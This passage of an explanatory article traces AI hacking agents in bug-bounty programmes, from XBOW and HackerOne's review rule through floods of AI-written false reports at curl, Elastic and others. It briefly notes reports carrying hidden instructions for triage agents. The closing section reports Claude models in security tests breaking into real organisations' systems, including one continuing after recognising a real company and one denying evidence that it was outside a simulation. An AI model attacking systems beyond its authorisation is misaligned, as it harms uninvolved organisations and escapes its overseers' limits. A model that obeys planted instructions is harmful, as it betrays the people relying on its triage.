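HackerOne listed hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a start-up had the resources to attack. XBOW therefore built software to score and rank websites, but people decided which features made a target interesting, such as login forms, security filters, the number of reachable pages and the underlying technology.

XBOW also had to find out what each programme allowed. Programmes don't always publish their policies in a form that software can read, so XBOW used language models to extract the rules and had staff sort out some of them by hand. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme removed XBOW because the programme did not allow "automatic scanners". Such a mistake can be worse than missing a flaw, because the attack is usually legal only with the programme's permission.

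De Moor, XBOW's founder, told CyberScoop that the user gives the system a web address and perhaps some extra information, such as login details. After that, he said, "off it goes" until it reports its exploits.

Engineers could still influence the results between runs. The system had a time budget for each task, and if a task took more than 100 attempts, XBOW saw this as a sign that the model needed adjusting, which de Moor called "AI magic". If the system then succeeds at a task it had failed before, the engineers deserve some of the credit, even though they didn't steer it in the usual sense.

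XBOW's validators tested each finding, and its security staff then reviewed it before submission. XBOW presented the staff review as a way of complying with HackerOne's policy, which suggests that it thought the system could manage without one. It is unclear from the published figures whether it could. De Moor put the false-positive rate at between zero and 10 per cent, depending on the type of flaw. At zero, staff would have had no false findings to discard, but at 10 per cent they would have had to discard about 118 to end up with the 1,060 or so reports that XBOW submitted. Staff also withdrew most of the 36 reports that ended up as "not applicable", so some unsuitable findings evidently got past the first review.

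XBOW has not published how long the review took, but it need not have taken long. At ten minutes a report, one person could have reviewed all 1,060 reports in about 177 hours, or a little over four working weeks.

The system therefore ran without people only from receiving a target until a validator accepted its exploit. The choice of targets was partly automatic. People supplied any logins, and they approved and took responsibility for every report. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, told CyberScoop that XBOW's workflow seemed "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which is more accurate than "no human input".

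The work was divided similarly in 2024. In the Illinois studies and DARPA's contest, people chose the targets and judged the results. XBOW's autumn 2024 system probably needed at least as much human help as the later version, although HackerOne did not yet have a special rule requiring a person to check a hackbot's findings.

### HackerOne's rules

HackerOne introduced that rule in February 2025, when Prins formally welcomed hackbots to the platform. A human expert must investigate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submitting it, whether or not the programme pays. The hackbot must also follow each programme's policy and HackerOne's code of conduct. Its operator is responsible for what it does and can collect bounties on the same terms as someone who found a flaw by hand.

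Prins qualified the ban on full autonomy with the word "yet". In practice, the ban applies just before submission, so a hackbot could apparently search unattended for a week as long as somebody checked the results.

Prins wanted a person involved partly because hackbots, like other powerful tools, could be misused, and partly because they understood context poorly. The word "yet" probably refers to the second reason, since better models could overcome it. The rule also has a practical advantage he did not mention, because the person who stands to earn the bounty has to check the report before the receiving organisation spends time on it. The rule's weakness is that HackerOne cannot easily tell whether that person tested the finding carefully or only glanced at it.

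Five months later, Prins wrote that HackerOne was seeing more "false or hallucinated vulnerabilities", which were hard to tell from real ones because a language model had written the reports. He praised XBOW's validators as a possible solution, but did not expect every hackbot builder to have anything as good. HackerOne would therefore have to offer validation itself, and it had released a first tool for this, Hai Insight Agent.

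Prins still wanted organisations to allow hackbots. He advised them to reconsider bans on "automated testing" and to judge reports by their quality, however they were produced. The programme that removed XBOW might have kept it under such a policy. He also suggested that organisations review what they paid for flaws at each level of severity, because hackbots were getting better at finding minor and medium ones.

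### What a false report costs

A false report now takes almost no effort to write, but somebody still has to read it. The best record of this problem comes from curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

*The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, January 2024) reviewed the 415 reports that curl had received through its bug bounty. Sixty-four described real vulnerabilities, and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were neither. Bad reports had never been a serious problem because they were usually easy to recognise, but language models made them look better, so they took longer to reject.

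A December 2023 report warned of a buffer overflow. It was in proper English, with plenty of detail and a suggested fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Within 19 minutes, Stenberg had read the relevant code three times without finding the flaw. He asked the sender several questions and received more invented details. By the afternoon he had closed the report because there was no overflow. He could not be certain that a model had written the replies, though they showed several signs of it. Another sender had admitted to using Bard, Google's chatbot, and that report was much quicker to dismiss.

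HackerOne lowers a sender's reputation for a worthless report, but Stenberg considered this a very small deterrent. The sender risks a few points for a chance of a cash reward, while the developers lose time they could have spent on real flaws.

None of curl's countermeasures solved the problem. In May 2025, Stenberg said that the project would ask all reporters whether they had used AI, and would instantly ban anyone who sent "AI slop", worthless machine-made material (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that point he knew of no valid security report to curl that had involved AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, the question about AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

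Hackbots probably caused little of this. The people Stenberg complained about in 2024 had given a chatbot some of curl's code and passed on its answer without testing whether the supposed flaw existed. A hackbot with validators has to demonstrate a flaw before reporting it. Stenberg suspected that year that even a tiny human check would greatly improve the results of such tools, and by 2026 he was arguing that the problem was people rather than AI.

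### Better reports, and too many of them

In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March, after a month of taking reports elsewhere, but would still not pay rewards. By April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report involved AI, and 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before people began sending AI-written reports.

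But the reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl received more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Good reports can take more work than bad ones because developers have to fix the flaws they describe. From 26 October, curl asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public so that more volunteers could help, even though this gave attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

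That November, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that examines open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, with code to reproduce them. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs but not security problems, and three were not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A demonstration could show what the software did, but somebody who knew what it was meant to do had to decide whether that was a vulnerability, as with the home storage devices that let users read any file by design. The same service had also led an Anthropic researcher to one of curl's most serious flaws in a long time.

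Many programmes that still paid for reports kept receiving ones that nobody had checked. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, reading them all would take 695 to 1,390 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. Most of that time goes on reports that Elastic rejects.

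Elastic responded by building a triage system from AI agents, which costs about $2 a report. In a test on 764 old reports, it agreed with the human decision 85 per cent of the time. Agreement alone is limited evidence that the system works, because a system that rejected almost everything would also agree with people most of the time if most reports were bad. In a sample of 300 reports used for tuning, people had accepted only 68 per cent of those the system recommended accepting. Elastic also has to guard against reports that contain hidden instructions for the agents. The system reduces the human work, but a person still makes the final decision on every report.

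GitHub, which hosts software projects, tried to discourage bad reports instead. Earlier in the year, it had said that it welcomed AI tools but expected researchers to validate the output and held them accountable for accuracy. In July, GitHub (2026) divided its programme in two. Researchers with a good record could join an invitation-only group that pays $1,000 for a minor flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. Everyone else would receive $250 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they establish a record, so a careless report uses up one of the four.

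Others had similar trouble. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple limited the number of open reports in August, raising concerns that credible ones would be delayed. Bugcrowd said its queues had grown by more than 334 per cent in three weeks, and blamed people using agents to mass-produce unverified reports. Agents can cause the same problem as chatbots if nobody validates their findings.

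The contrast with curl suggests that bounties attract slop. Curl's slop disappeared soon after the project ended its rewards, while programmes that offered bounties still had plenty. Better models probably helped too, since developers of many other open-source projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. The two changes came so close together that curl's experience alone cannot separate their effects.

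HackerOne's updated code of conduct, as Lee describes it, still holds researchers responsible for the quality of their reports, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft. The company has also built ways to detect violations and act on them. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz in November 2026 that people were still better at judging what a flaw meant for the affected organisation, but she would not predict how long this would last.

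### Attacks on the wrong targets

By 2026 agents could work alone for much longer, so the limits people set for them mattered more. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets in capture-the-flag exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

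The incidents involved seven runs, in each of which a single copy of a model worked without human intervention for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In February 2024, the Illinois group's agents had ten minutes per attempt. The newer agents also got into systems that nobody had prepared for them. At least two of the organisations did not notice until Anthropic told them.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its mistake, but usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three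 incidents more to the set-up than to the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

These models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public versions, and four incidents are weak evidence of how often such mistakes would happen in ordinary use. But they show that an agent can hack largely on its own and still be unreliable at judging what it has permission to hack. At XBOW, people had helped judge this by reading the programmes' rules.

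Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and in a simulated version of its test it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended.
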